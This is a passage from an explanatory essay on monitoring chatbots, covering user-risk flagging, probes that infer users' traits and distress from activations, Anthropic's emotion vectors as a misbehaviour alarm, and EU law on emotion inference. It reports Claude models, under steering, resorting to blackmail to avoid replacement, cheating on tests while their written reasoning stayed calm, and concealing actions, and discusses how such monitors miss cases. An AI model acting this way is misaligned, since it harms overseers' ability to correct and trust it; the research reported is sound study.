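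The human reviewers are another weak point. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. It isn't clear how this backlog affects Trusted Contact, which has its own one-hour target. Even an hour may be too long for someone in immediate danger. OpenAI says it strives to meet the target, but it did not say in its announcement how often reviewers do.

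OpenAI has also left reports from outside the company unanswered. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's European form to report harmful content in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI answered only one of the 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test concerned ChatGPT's output, so it doesn't show how quickly OpenAI reviews users its own systems flag.

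### Missed cases and false alarms

When the system misjudges whether someone is at risk of self-harm, that user bears most of the harm. A user it misses may get no help, and one it flags by mistake may have to explain to a frightened relative that nothing is wrong. A notice could harm a teenager whose distress is about the parent who receives it. Trusted Contact reduces this risk for adults by letting them choose who is notified, although someone chosen months ago may no longer be safe to tell.

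When ChatGPT flags possible threats to others, missed cases and false alarms harm different people. Strangers can die if a threat is missed, while a false alarm can bring the police to the door of someone who was writing a crime novel or venting about an employer. Better outcomes for one group don't make up for harm to the other, so accuracy alone can't determine the threshold.

A correct flag can also lead to a poor response. OpenAI detected and banned the Tumbler Ridge user's first account, but the user returned under a new one. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by leaving the person to use another chatbot. A ban may deny someone a tool for planning violence, but it also ends a conversation the company could have monitored for further signs.

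Missed cases are much more visible than false alarms. After a death, relatives, journalists and courts can obtain the chats and ask why nobody acted. A person who receives an unnecessary police visit may never learn that a chatbot company caused it, and has good reason not to publicise it. This puts pressure on companies to report more, whether or not reporting does more good than harm. OpenAI's more flexible criteria may be an improvement, but they will probably also produce more mistaken referrals.

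OpenAI's announcements of these measures contain almost no data on outcomes. The company did not report how many notices it had sent to parents, how many users it had referred to the police, or how often the recipients found that the user was in danger. Its tests of safe responses measure what ChatGPT writes, not what happens to the user afterwards. Even the annual totals that Geist proposes would not show whether referrals prevent attacks, because when no attack follows a referral, the police may have prevented one or the user may never have intended one.

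## Reading a user's traits from a model's internal activations

OpenAI flags ChatGPT users based on what they write and how they behave. A developer could also draw conclusions about users from the model's activations. A 2024 experiment used probes to infer users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and later studies have tried to infer distress and self-harm in the same way.

### The 2024 experiment

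*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether a chatbot forms a "user model", an internal representation of the person it is talking to. The paper studies Llama-2-Chat-13B, a Meta model that anyone can download and examine.

To train probes, the researchers needed chats labelled with each user's traits, but real chats rarely have such labels. They therefore used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to simulate users with a given trait, such as an adolescent or someone with a high income, and generated about 13,900 conversations. The labels divided age into four groups, gender into two, and education and socioeconomic status into three each.

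The researchers trained reading probes on the model's activations after an added prompt that asked it about the user. They trained control probes on the activations at the end of the user's message, with no added prompt. The reading probes identified the right category in 94% to 98% of test conversations, depending on the trait, and the control probes in 91% to 96%. Control probes are closer to what a developer would run on live chats, because they need no extra prompt.

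Chen and colleagues also used the control probes to steer the model. When they pushed its activations in the direction associated with a different kind of user, its replies changed to suit that user.

Finally, they built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows the probes' estimates beside the chat and lets the user change them. In a study of 19 people, the estimates were right 78% of the time after six turns of conversation, and less often for women. The drop from over 90% is unsurprising, since real people don't write in order to reveal their age or class, but 78% is only a rough figure because the study was small. Some participants worried about their privacy.

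A brief remark can also change the estimates. Berkman Klein Center's *black box* (2025), an article from a Harvard research centre, explains that "Hi, how are you?" might change a user's estimated age from "child" to "adolescent" or "adult". Mentioning a transistor radio might change it to "older adult", which would be wrong for a teenager who repairs old electronics. The article also lists racial background among the dashboard's categories, though it was not one of the four original traits.

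### What the wording gives away

A probe can score well because the model's activations encode an inference about the user, or only because the input text makes the trait obvious. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe's score with a "floor", the score that a simple classifier reaches from the input text alone.

Garg trained a classifier to predict user traits, using the conversations Chen and colleagues had released. It used only the frequencies of words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters, without a language model. The table compares its accuracy with that of the published probes. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy when it was trained on chats written by GPT-3.5 and tested on chats written by Llama-2-Chat.

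| Trait | Guessing the most common answer | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Wording alone, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% | No data |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% | 90% |

Every reading probe scored within the wording classifier's margin of error, and every control probe scored below the classifier. The classifier did about as well when Garg gave it only the user's messages, without the chatbot's replies, so the clues were in what the role-played users wrote.

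Garg measures what a probe adds as a share of the room left above the floor:

(probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, which Garg sets to 1 here. For gender, the reading probe's share is (0.94 − 0.92) ÷ (1 − 0.92), or about 25%. Because the denominator is so small, one more percentage point of accuracy would raise the share to about 38%, so Garg relies on the raw scores for these traits.

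Some well-known probes pass this test easily. Earlier researchers trained probes to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. The same probes could also tell correct Spanish–English translations from incorrect ones with 97% accuracy. A classifier trained on the wording of the same number statements scored 49% on the translations, no better than guessing. In that case, the activations contained information about truth that was not apparent from the wording.

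### Why the reanalysis doesn't protect users

The reanalysis weakens the evidence that Llama-2-Chat forms an internal model of its user, but it doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks one. The role-played chats can't settle the question because they were meant to make the user's trait visible. A better test would use chats whose wording doesn't reveal the trait.

Steering provides separate evidence, since a word-counting classifier can't change a model's replies. It shows that changing the activations affects what the model writes, but not that the model normally relies on the same information. For example, a follow-up on a smaller model, Llama-3.2 3B, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, reports that probes could identify the user's age group accurately, yet the model became better at acting on that information when the experimenter steered it towards the correct group.

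A similar gap appears in how models handle private information. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, trained probes that classified almost perfectly whether sharing a piece of information would be appropriate. But in role-play scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B disclosed private information 42.5% of the time, so a high probe score is poor evidence of how a model will behave. Garg's objection may also apply to these probes, because they were trained on examples built from templates whose wording differed between the appropriate and inappropriate cases.

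An operator can infer a user's age without settling any of this. If the reanalysis is right that word counts work as well as activations, the operator can use either. Anyone else who holds the text can use word counts, so more companies could profile users than if profiling required access to the model's internals.

The accuracy of such profiling on real users is less certain. The wording classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 92% to 76% just because a different language model had written the test chats. The 78% from the dashboard study and Zaman and Garimella's results, in which a language model classified nearly half of the women as men, suggest similar errors with real people. An operator's guesses would be accurate enough to interest advertisers but wrong for a large minority of users.

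Probes can also keep estimating a user's traits throughout a chat. In the Llama-3.2 experiment, the probes' age estimate changed immediately when the model was told that a new user had taken over, and usually within about one turn when it was not. On a shared family account, a log of these estimates could show when a child took over from a parent. Developers could use this to turn on protections for the child, but the log would also record who in the household was using the chatbot and when.

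### Probes for distress and self-harm

Probes for a user's mental state have done worse than those for age and gender, at least on realistic text. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) tested four small open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used 400 social media posts from one dataset and 600 from another, half of them labelled as self-harm. For every layer, they trained a probe on the activations at each post's last token.

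The researchers measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random self-harm post higher than a random other post. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best probes reached 0.70 to 0.82 on the first dataset and 0.92 to 0.97 on the second. The choice of dataset affected the results more than the choice of model. The researchers attribute this partly to figurative language in the first dataset and cleaner labels in the second.

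On the harder dataset, the probes missed self-harm posts that used metaphors or referred to news and pop culture. Their false positives were mostly posts that advocated for mental health, carried content warnings or described someone else's crisis. A chatbot user who asks how to help a suicidal friend could easily trigger the same probes, just as such users trigger Anthropic's helpline banner.

In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) trained probes to predict a user's distress from the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The labels came from another language model, which rated the user's distress in excerpts from support dialogues and real ChatGPT logs as "none", "mild" or "moderate+". The average F1 score across the three labels was about 0.76 for Llama and 0.70 for OLMo. Mild distress was the hardest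 to detect, with an F1 of about 0.61.

The probes agreed much less with human ratings. The researchers cut 472 Reddit posts into fragments and sent them to the Llama model one at a time, as if a user were gradually explaining a problem. The probes' estimate matched the human rating of the post in 56.8% of cases. In posts that people had rated as showing no distress, the probes classified only 17.6% of turns as "none", with 55.4% as "mild" and 27% as "moderate+".

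Part of this mismatch is an artefact, because people rated whole posts while the probes scored a conversation that was still unfolding. Star and colleagues also argue that the probes don't need to match human ratings, because they are meant to capture the model's own impression of the user. But they trained the probes to reproduce another model's labels, so it isn't clear whose impression the probes capture. Either way, a developer that used them to decide when to alert a relative would see moderate distress or worse in more than a quarter of the turns from apparently untroubled posts.

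Specific emotions are even harder to read from activations. In *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), the accuracy of probes on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.29 on German plays to 0.55 on the English version of the EmoEvent dataset. It was 0.50 on the Spanish version and 0.36 on a Hindi dataset. The datasets differ in their labels and type of writing, so these figures don't show how much language affects accuracy.

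*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) covers 400,000 utterances and reports that emotion remains detectable in the activations after hundreds of tokens. A developer that starts measuring only after the user has changed the subject might therefore still detect the earlier emotion.

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros did not report how accurate predictions from the wording alone would have been, and Star and colleagues don't mention such a comparison when describing their checks. Without one, the scores provide little evidence about whether these models represent a user's distress beyond what the text states. The scores do show roughly how well an operator with a similar probe could sort similar text.

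### Running probes on live traffic

To run a probe on real users, a developer must choose where in the model to take the activations. Kramár and colleagues used one layer from the middle of Gemini. Khatri's Undercurrent lets the operator choose the layers, the point within each layer and the tokens, such as the last token of the prompt or every second token of the reply.

The best layer to probe varies by trait. The self-harm probes worked best in the last or next-to-last layer, while the best distress probes for Llama-3.1-8B were in layers 10, 14 and 15. A developer would have to test the layers separately for each trait and each new model.

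Servers process many users' messages together, so at any moment the model may be working on one large table of numbers in which some rows come from one person's prompt and others from a stranger's reply. Undercurrent tracks which row belongs to which request at every step, because otherwise it could stop the wrong person's reply. A live probe that can intervene is therefore never anonymous at the point of capture, since the software has to link each row to a request, though the operator can discard that link afterwards.

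The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* updates a small internal state at each token, so its score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one. A distress probe with the same design would produce a running estimate over the whole conversation.

A simple probe adds very little computation to running the model. In Llama 3.2-3B, one of the models in the self-harm study, each layer represents a token as 3,072 numbers, so a simple probe needs 3,072 multiplications per token. The model itself needs roughly 3 billion, about a million times as many. Running 20 such probes, each for a different trait, would add only about 1/50,000 to the model's computation.

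More elaborate probes also require little extra computation. The cyber-misuse probe has about 350,000 parameters, while the model it monitors uses about 23 billion for each token. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the server's output by 0.6%, although the developers gave the probe an additional processor. Khatri tested eight small neural-network probes on a laptop with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and found that they added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7%. Khatri makes no claim about the delay on the graphics processors that commercial services use.

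Claude Code's swear-word filter is crude, and one reason to use it is that it is cheap to run. A probe for frustration would also be cheap, so cost would no longer be a reason to choose the filter. A probe for depression or pregnancy would be just as cheap if someone trained one that worked.

### What Undercurrent records

Khatri demonstrated Undercurrent with a probe for toxic language in GPT-2. The probe gave a friendly comment about a recipe a score of 0.025, and Undercurrent let the reply continue. An insult scored 0.991, so Undercurrent stopped the reply after one token and returned the verdict with the reason for stopping. Khatri stresses that this was a demonstration and not a usable toxicity detector.

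The software can write probe results to a local file or send them to another system over the web. By default, its logs record the dimensions and number format of activations but not their values. It also removes the prompt's text by default from records it sends over the web. Khatri describes this removal only for web transmission, so operators who use the local file should check what it contains. Operators can add filters to remove other fields.

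These defaults still leave the verdict, which may be the most sensitive part if someone can match it to an account.

Undercurrent's documentation discourages covert surveillance and the inference of sensitive personal traits. It recommends that operators disclose what they monitor and keep the results only as long as they need them. The software does not enforce this advice, and its Apache 2.0 licence permits any use. Operators supply their own probes, and the library cannot determine whether a probe detects grief or requests for malware.

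### Whether activations and scores are personal data

Khatri notes that activations and verdicts both come from what the user typed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A distress score stored with an account or request number fits that definition well if the developer can trace the number to a user.

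A probe's score doesn't have to be correct to be personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. A probe's mistaken classification of a user as suicidal would presumably count too. Whether it would also count as health data, which has stronger protection, is a separate legal question.

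Someone with access to a model can reconstruct the text it processed from its activations, even though nobody can read the activations directly. A model produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, whenever it processes the same text in the same way. An attacker who has the model and the stored activations for each token of a message can therefore try every possible first token until one produces matching activations, then do the same for the second token, and so on.

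With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, guessing a seven-token message such as "I can't do this any more" one token at a time would take at most 896,000 attempts, while guessing the whole message at once could take more than 10³⁵.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in almost all models of the usual design, different texts produce different activations. They also recovered exact prompts from activations, token by token. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, each from a single embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Those embeddings came from models built for search, not from a chatbot's internal layers.

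Recovering a user's messages from activations is harder if the developer averages the activations over a long chat, stores them with less precision or keeps them away from anyone who has the model. Recovering messages from a single probe score is impossible, because countless messages would produce the same score. But the developer always has the model, so it can't treat activations for every token as anonymous just because people can't read them.

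Developers can also reuse stored activations for new purposes without reconstructing any of the user's text. A developer might save activations to improve a probe for cyberattacks, then train a probe for depression a year later and run it on the same files. A stored score records only what the original probe measured, so for most monitoring, keeping the score and discarding the activations would limit later uses considerably.

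Storage costs give developers some reason not to keep activations. At the precision Undercurrent uses, activations from one layer of Llama 3.2-3B take up about 12 kilobytes per token, so a 1,000-token chat would need about 12 megabytes, compared with roughly 5 kilobytes for the text. A developer that already keeps the text has little reason to keep the activations too. The risk is greater where a company promises to delete chats or not to retain them, because activations left in a training set could preserve much of what the user believes is gone.

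## Anthropic's emotion vectors and the monitoring of a model's own states

A developer may want to read activations only to check on the model. Anthropic has proposed doing this with emotion vectors. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted these activation patterns from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that changing them changes how the model behaves. They stress that this does not show that the model feels anything.

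### Extracting and checking the vectors

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories across all the words. The researchers instructed Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through the character's behaviour, thoughts and circumstances.

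The team then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards. The vector for desperation is a difference between two averages:

v(desperate) = average for "desperate" stories − average for all 171 emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being fiction. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues. They took readings by using each vector like the weights of an ordinary probe.

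On a large collection of other documents, each vector responded most strongly to passages that illustrated its emotion. But emotional passages often contain words that give the emotion away, so the team also wrote messages that varied almost only in a number. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose increased to life-threatening levels, the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell, both measured just before the model's reply.

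In another version, the user says they feel great, have no more pain and want more Tylenol. The "terrified" reading was higher for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, even on the user's cheerful words. Nobody in the conversation had expressed fear, so the vector was responding to the danger.

### Steering the model towards desperation

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting it. In one scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it must write code for tests that it can pass only by cheating. The table shows how often it resorted to blackmail or cheated on one such coding task. The steering strength was 5% of the typical size of the activations.

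| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. The blackmail results come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

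Other vectors had less intuitive effects. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so negative emotion alone doesn't explain the behavior. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral doubts.

### The proposal for an early warning

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using the vectors to monitor a model in real time. A strong reading for desperation or anger could trigger closer checks on the model's output, human review or an attempt to calm the model's internal state. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, describes spikes in desperation or panic as a possible early warning of misbehaviour. Anthropic argues that such monitoring might work better than watching for a list of specific bad behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations.

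The main reason to monitor a model's activations is that its text may reveal nothing about its internal state. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model towards "desperate", it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This makes it riskier to forbid developers to monitor activations.

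The vectors also respond without steering. In its April 2026 safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a task in which a software tool returned no output. The "desperate" reading rose gradually over 847 attempts to get around the problem. During those attempts the model also wrote the comment "This is getting desperate" in its code, so the reading was not the only sign. In some other cases, readings for negative emotions rose before the model cheated.

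Steering shows that desperation can cause misbehaviour, but there is weaker evidence that readings taken without steering predict it, as an alarm would require. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each and found higher "desperate" readings in the versions that produced more blackmail. A reading taken before the reply is identical in all 50 runs of a version, so it can mark a situation as risky but can't be used to predict which replies will contain blackmail. The researchers present the monitor as a possible use of their vectors and don't report how many cases it would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

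### Whose desperation the alarm would record

The vectors can respond to other people's emotions as well as those of the model's own character. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic found that the "desperate" vector first responded to emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet, and only later to the model's reasoning about its own situation. An alarm triggered by that vector could therefore have recorded information about someone who wasn't using the chatbot.

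To find out how the model distinguishes between two speakers, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, randomly assigning an emotion to each speaker. They then extracted four kinds of vector, one for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turn, and found that these fell into two groups.

| Whose emotion | During the user's message | During the model's reply |
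|---|---|---|
| The user's | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The "present speaker" vectors were very similar whether the speaker was the user or the assistant. They were nearly perpendicular to the "other speaker" vectors, so the model represents the two speakers' emotions largely separately. The original vectors, taken from stories, were closer to the "present speaker" vectors. Replacing the user and assistant with two generic characters produced similar vectors, so the team found no direction specific to the assistant's own emotions.

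The study included a message in which a user says they have been out of work for 18 months, have no savings and have just received an eviction notice. The "desperate" vector activated on this message. An alarm that measured the vector at every token would probably go off while the model was still reading, so the log entry would be about the user.

The developer could instead take readings only during the model's reply, when the user's emotion is mostly in the "other speaker" direction. This would help considerably. In eight conversations written so that the user's and assistant's emotions should differ, readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with readings just before the reply. The later readings also predicted the reply's emotional content better, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the earlier ones.

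But the researchers chose those eight messages because they expected the two speakers' emotions to diverge. The "desperate" reading for the eviction message came from just before the reply, where a monitor of the model would ideally measure, and the user's circumstances still affected it.

The user's feelings can also affect the reading later in the reply. When a text referred back to someone, the vector for that person's emotion became active again, so a considerate reply that acknowledges the eviction could raise the reading. Earlier remarks also affect the reading. In one test, a user said that the marriage had been going either well or badly, then described plans for an anniversary party. The description was identical in both versions, but the readings differed, most clearly just before the reply.

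A more elaborate alarm could measure both directions and go off only when the "present speaker" reading was high and the "other speaker" reading was low. The software would then have to estimate the user's despair to exclude it. It could discard the estimate immediately, but a developer that kept it would have a purpose-built detector of users' emotions. The alarm would also miss cases in which a desperate user had pushed the model into a similar state, because the two directions, though perpendicular, can both be active at once.

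The sources can therefore be only partly separated, so the log cannot be treated as information about the model alone. Even moderate mixing matters if despairing users are much more common than misbehaving models. Suppose that, in a million chats, 1,000 involve a despairing user and 10 involve a model about to misbehave under pressure. If the alarm goes off in nine of those 10 chats and in a fifth of the chats with despairing users, 200 of its 209 records will be about users.

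Anthropic's tests suggest that users' distress could dominate the readings. *Emotion Probes*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview report, reports that the model's readings were significantly more positive on questions about its own circumstances than on messages from distressed users. Earlier models did not show this difference.

The benefit of the alarm is also least certain in these conversations. The evidence linking desperation to blackmail or cheating comes from models handling email and code. In ordinary conversation, Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering towards "desperate" made replies harsher. That would matter to someone in crisis, but developers could detect harshness by reviewing the replies. An alarm limited to coding and other automated work would keep most of the demonstrated benefit and avoid most intimate conversations, though it could still pick up the emotions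 of people in the emails and documents the model reads.

Calming the model automatically could be harmful too. Steering towards "calm" or "loving" made the model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. For example, the model normally disagreed politely with a user who claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, but it encouraged the belief when steered strongly towards "loving".

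### Emotions a speaker hides

Another set of vectors would be even more intrusive if a developer used them on users. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion but displays another, such as a man who is desperate after losing a promotion but tells a colleague he is fine. The resulting "deflection" vectors activated when the context implied an emotion that the speaker did not express. The desperation deflection vector activated on "No no no, it's just family stuff", a reply to someone who had asked whether anything was wrong.

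Steering with these vectors made characters deny an emotion, which suggests that the vectors represent the denial. They don't directly reveal a hidden feeling, but a record that a user appears to be denying despair would still expose something the user had chosen not to say.

The team also trained a single classifier to identify a speaker's underlying emotion, whether or not the speaker expressed it. On artificial dialogues in which the speaker hid the emotion, it picked the right one of 15 in 76% of cases, compared with about 7% by chance. But on natural documents, the passages with the highest scores contained little discernible emotion, and the researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training data. A developer that relied on the 76% figure would badly overestimate how well it could detect emotions users hide.

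### Replications on open models

Other researchers have found similar vectors in models that anyone can download. They compared the two main directions of variation among the vectors with people's ratings of emotion words for valence (negative to positive) and arousal (calm to excited). Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original method closely, studying Google's Gemma 2 27B before any training as an assistant and using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller models and far fewer stories. The table shows the correlations with human ratings.

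| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The figures for the two smaller models are the best from any layer, so they are somewhat inflated. The valence results are still strong. The arousal results depend heavily on who wrote the stories, and Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated because it appeared only with all 171 emotions and in the later layers. This is a problem for an alarm that needs to distinguish panic from grief, since both are strongly negative and differ mainly in arousal.

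Hollowell also examined which words produced the highest readings. For the "desperate" vector, most of the top passages had no relevant emotional content. The peaks fell on contractions such as "don't" and "couldn't", and one top passage came from a combustion engine patent. A similar vector might therefore respond to "I can't do this any more" because of "can't" rather than any distress. Across all 171 vectors, 52.6% of the highest readings fell on numbers, punctuation, spaces or function words such as "the".

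The vectors did better on whole passages. Each vector's average reading on stories about its emotion was at least one standard deviation above its average on ordinary text, and the median gap was about two. The weakest vectors were those for general distress, including "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt", all below 1.2 standard deviations. If readings on ordinary text followed a bell curve, an alarm set at the average level of the "upset" stories would flag more than 11% of ordinary text. An alarm should therefore use the average over a passage instead of a single spike, but even then it might flag everyday complaints as distress.

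Neither replication tested whether the vectors affect behaviour. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much simpler task in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*. They removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models and measured how well the models could still tell positive tweets from negative ones. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions of matched strength. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and not statistically significant. They conclude that their results "do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism". Their models and task are too different from Anthropic's to refute the steering results, but none of these three studies independently confirms that desperation makes a model cheat or use blackmail.

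### Emotions or situations

The vectors' names may also be misleading. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may track a model's situation, such as having few options left, rather than an emotion. People usually describe such a situation in the language of desperation, so a vector taken from stories about desperation would respond to it. Steering would still work to the extent that the emotional label matches the situation, but a monitor could miss dangerous situations that people don't describe in emotional terms.

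Peiris cites a case in which Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to prove an unprovable inequality. The "desperate" reading rose while the model was stuck and fell when it settled on a trivial special case. Readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a final proof that was wrong. Peiris thinks this pattern fits a model that has found a way forward better than it fits a model with an emotion. The pattern is weak evidence for that view, since people also feel satisfied with wrong answers.

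A stronger point is that an alarm for desperation or panic would miss some harmful behavior. In other Mythos Preview tests, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and vectors for negative emotions made them less likely. The alarm would not go off if a model deleted files while its readings showed positive emotions. It would also miss the lack of nervousness that increased blackmail in Sonnet 4.5.

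Anthropic also documented cases in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions, but the company analysed them with other tools and did not report emotion readings for them. Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on those cases. If the readings did not change while the other tools detected concealment, emotion monitoring would have missed some of the most worrying behaviour.

High readings have other possible explanations. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a collection of emotional scenarios paired with neutral versions, warns that a probe for admiration might really be detecting interest. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the user who faces eviction, because even if the vector tracks situations, the log still suggests that the user has run out of options.

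### Whether a model has an interest in not being read

Some of the concern about monitoring could extend to the model. According to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026), Anthropic considers it increasingly likely, as models grow more powerful, that they have experiences, interests or welfare that matter in their own right. If they do, reading a model's internal states without its agreement might wrong it in a way similar to reading a person's diary without permission.

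Models' stated preferences give this argument little support. When Anthropic asked five models to choose between a minor act of helpfulness and protection from "feature steering and manipulation", they chose the protection 87% of the time on average. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* reports that a later model, Mythos 5, was concerned about steering outside safety and research. Both objections concern changing a model's states, not reading them. When Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 rank 64 activities, it placed being "free from human oversight and monitoring" above only nine others, most of which were serious crimes.

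These answers are poor evidence either way, because developers train models how to talk about themselves. Mythos 5's emotion readings even became more positive when the interviewer claimed to be from Anthropic's model welfare team. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* warns that a company that relies on such reports and readings may end up optimising them instead of the welfare they are meant to indicate.

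If a model has welfare, it might benefit from being monitored. Anthropic has sometimes used signs of negative emotion during training to find and fix badly designed tasks. This doesn't require access to users' private conversations.

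## The EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

Whether a company in the European Union may infer a person's emotions depends mainly on where the person is and what data the company uses. Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education. The ban covers systems that analyse a person's voice, face or typing rhythm. According to the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025), the ban does not cover systems that analyse written text, which is most of what people give chatbots. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

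### The conditions of the ban

Article 5(1)(f) applies only when four conditions are all met. An AI system must infer emotions, and it must do so in a workplace or an educational institution. Someone must place the system on the market, put it into service for that purpose, or use it. The system must not be in place for medical or safety reasons. Because the ban covers supply as well as use, both the developer of an emotion-reading office assistant and the employer that uses it can violate the ban.

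The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly. Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, lists examples from happiness and anger to shame and amusement, and the list is not exhaustive. A company can't avoid the ban by relabelling anger as an "angry attitude". But pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, because they are physical states, and merely detecting a smile or a raised voice doesn't count as inferring an emotion. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but not to infer from their faces that they are happy.

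"Workplace" is just as broad and includes virtual spaces. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. In education, it applies at every level and covers admissions. Whether the ban applies depends on whose emotions the system infers. It stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'. Similarly, a school may not require its students to use a language app that reads emotions, but a private learner may use one.

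The Commission also allows some uses in training, although Article 5(1)(f) does not mention them. A call centre may use emotion recognition to help an employee practise, provided that the results don't reach human resources and can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion.

### Why typing rhythm counts and text does not

Article 5(1)(f) does not itself limit the ban to biometric data. The Commission takes that limit from Article 3(39), which defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. The Act's other rules on emotion recognition use this definition, and the Commission argues that the ban should have a similar scope. Recital 44 supports this reading because it also refers to inferences from biometric data. The exclusion of text from the ban is therefore a well-supported interpretation,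 while its exclusion from the other rules follows from the definition.

The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This covers typing rhythm, because it measures how a person moves, but not the words they type. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis is software that identifies the tone of an article, which is very different from an intimate conversation. But the Commission also more generally excludes from the ban any system that infers emotions without biometric data. Claude Code's filter for swear words would therefore fall outside the ban even when it runs on a programmer's work computer.

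*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, questions the Commission's definition of biometric data. Under the GDPR, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. The Commission does not apply that requirement to the AI Act, although under recital 14 of the Act the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If a court adopted the GDPR's definition, software that recognises anger in a voice but can't identify the speaker might not be banned.

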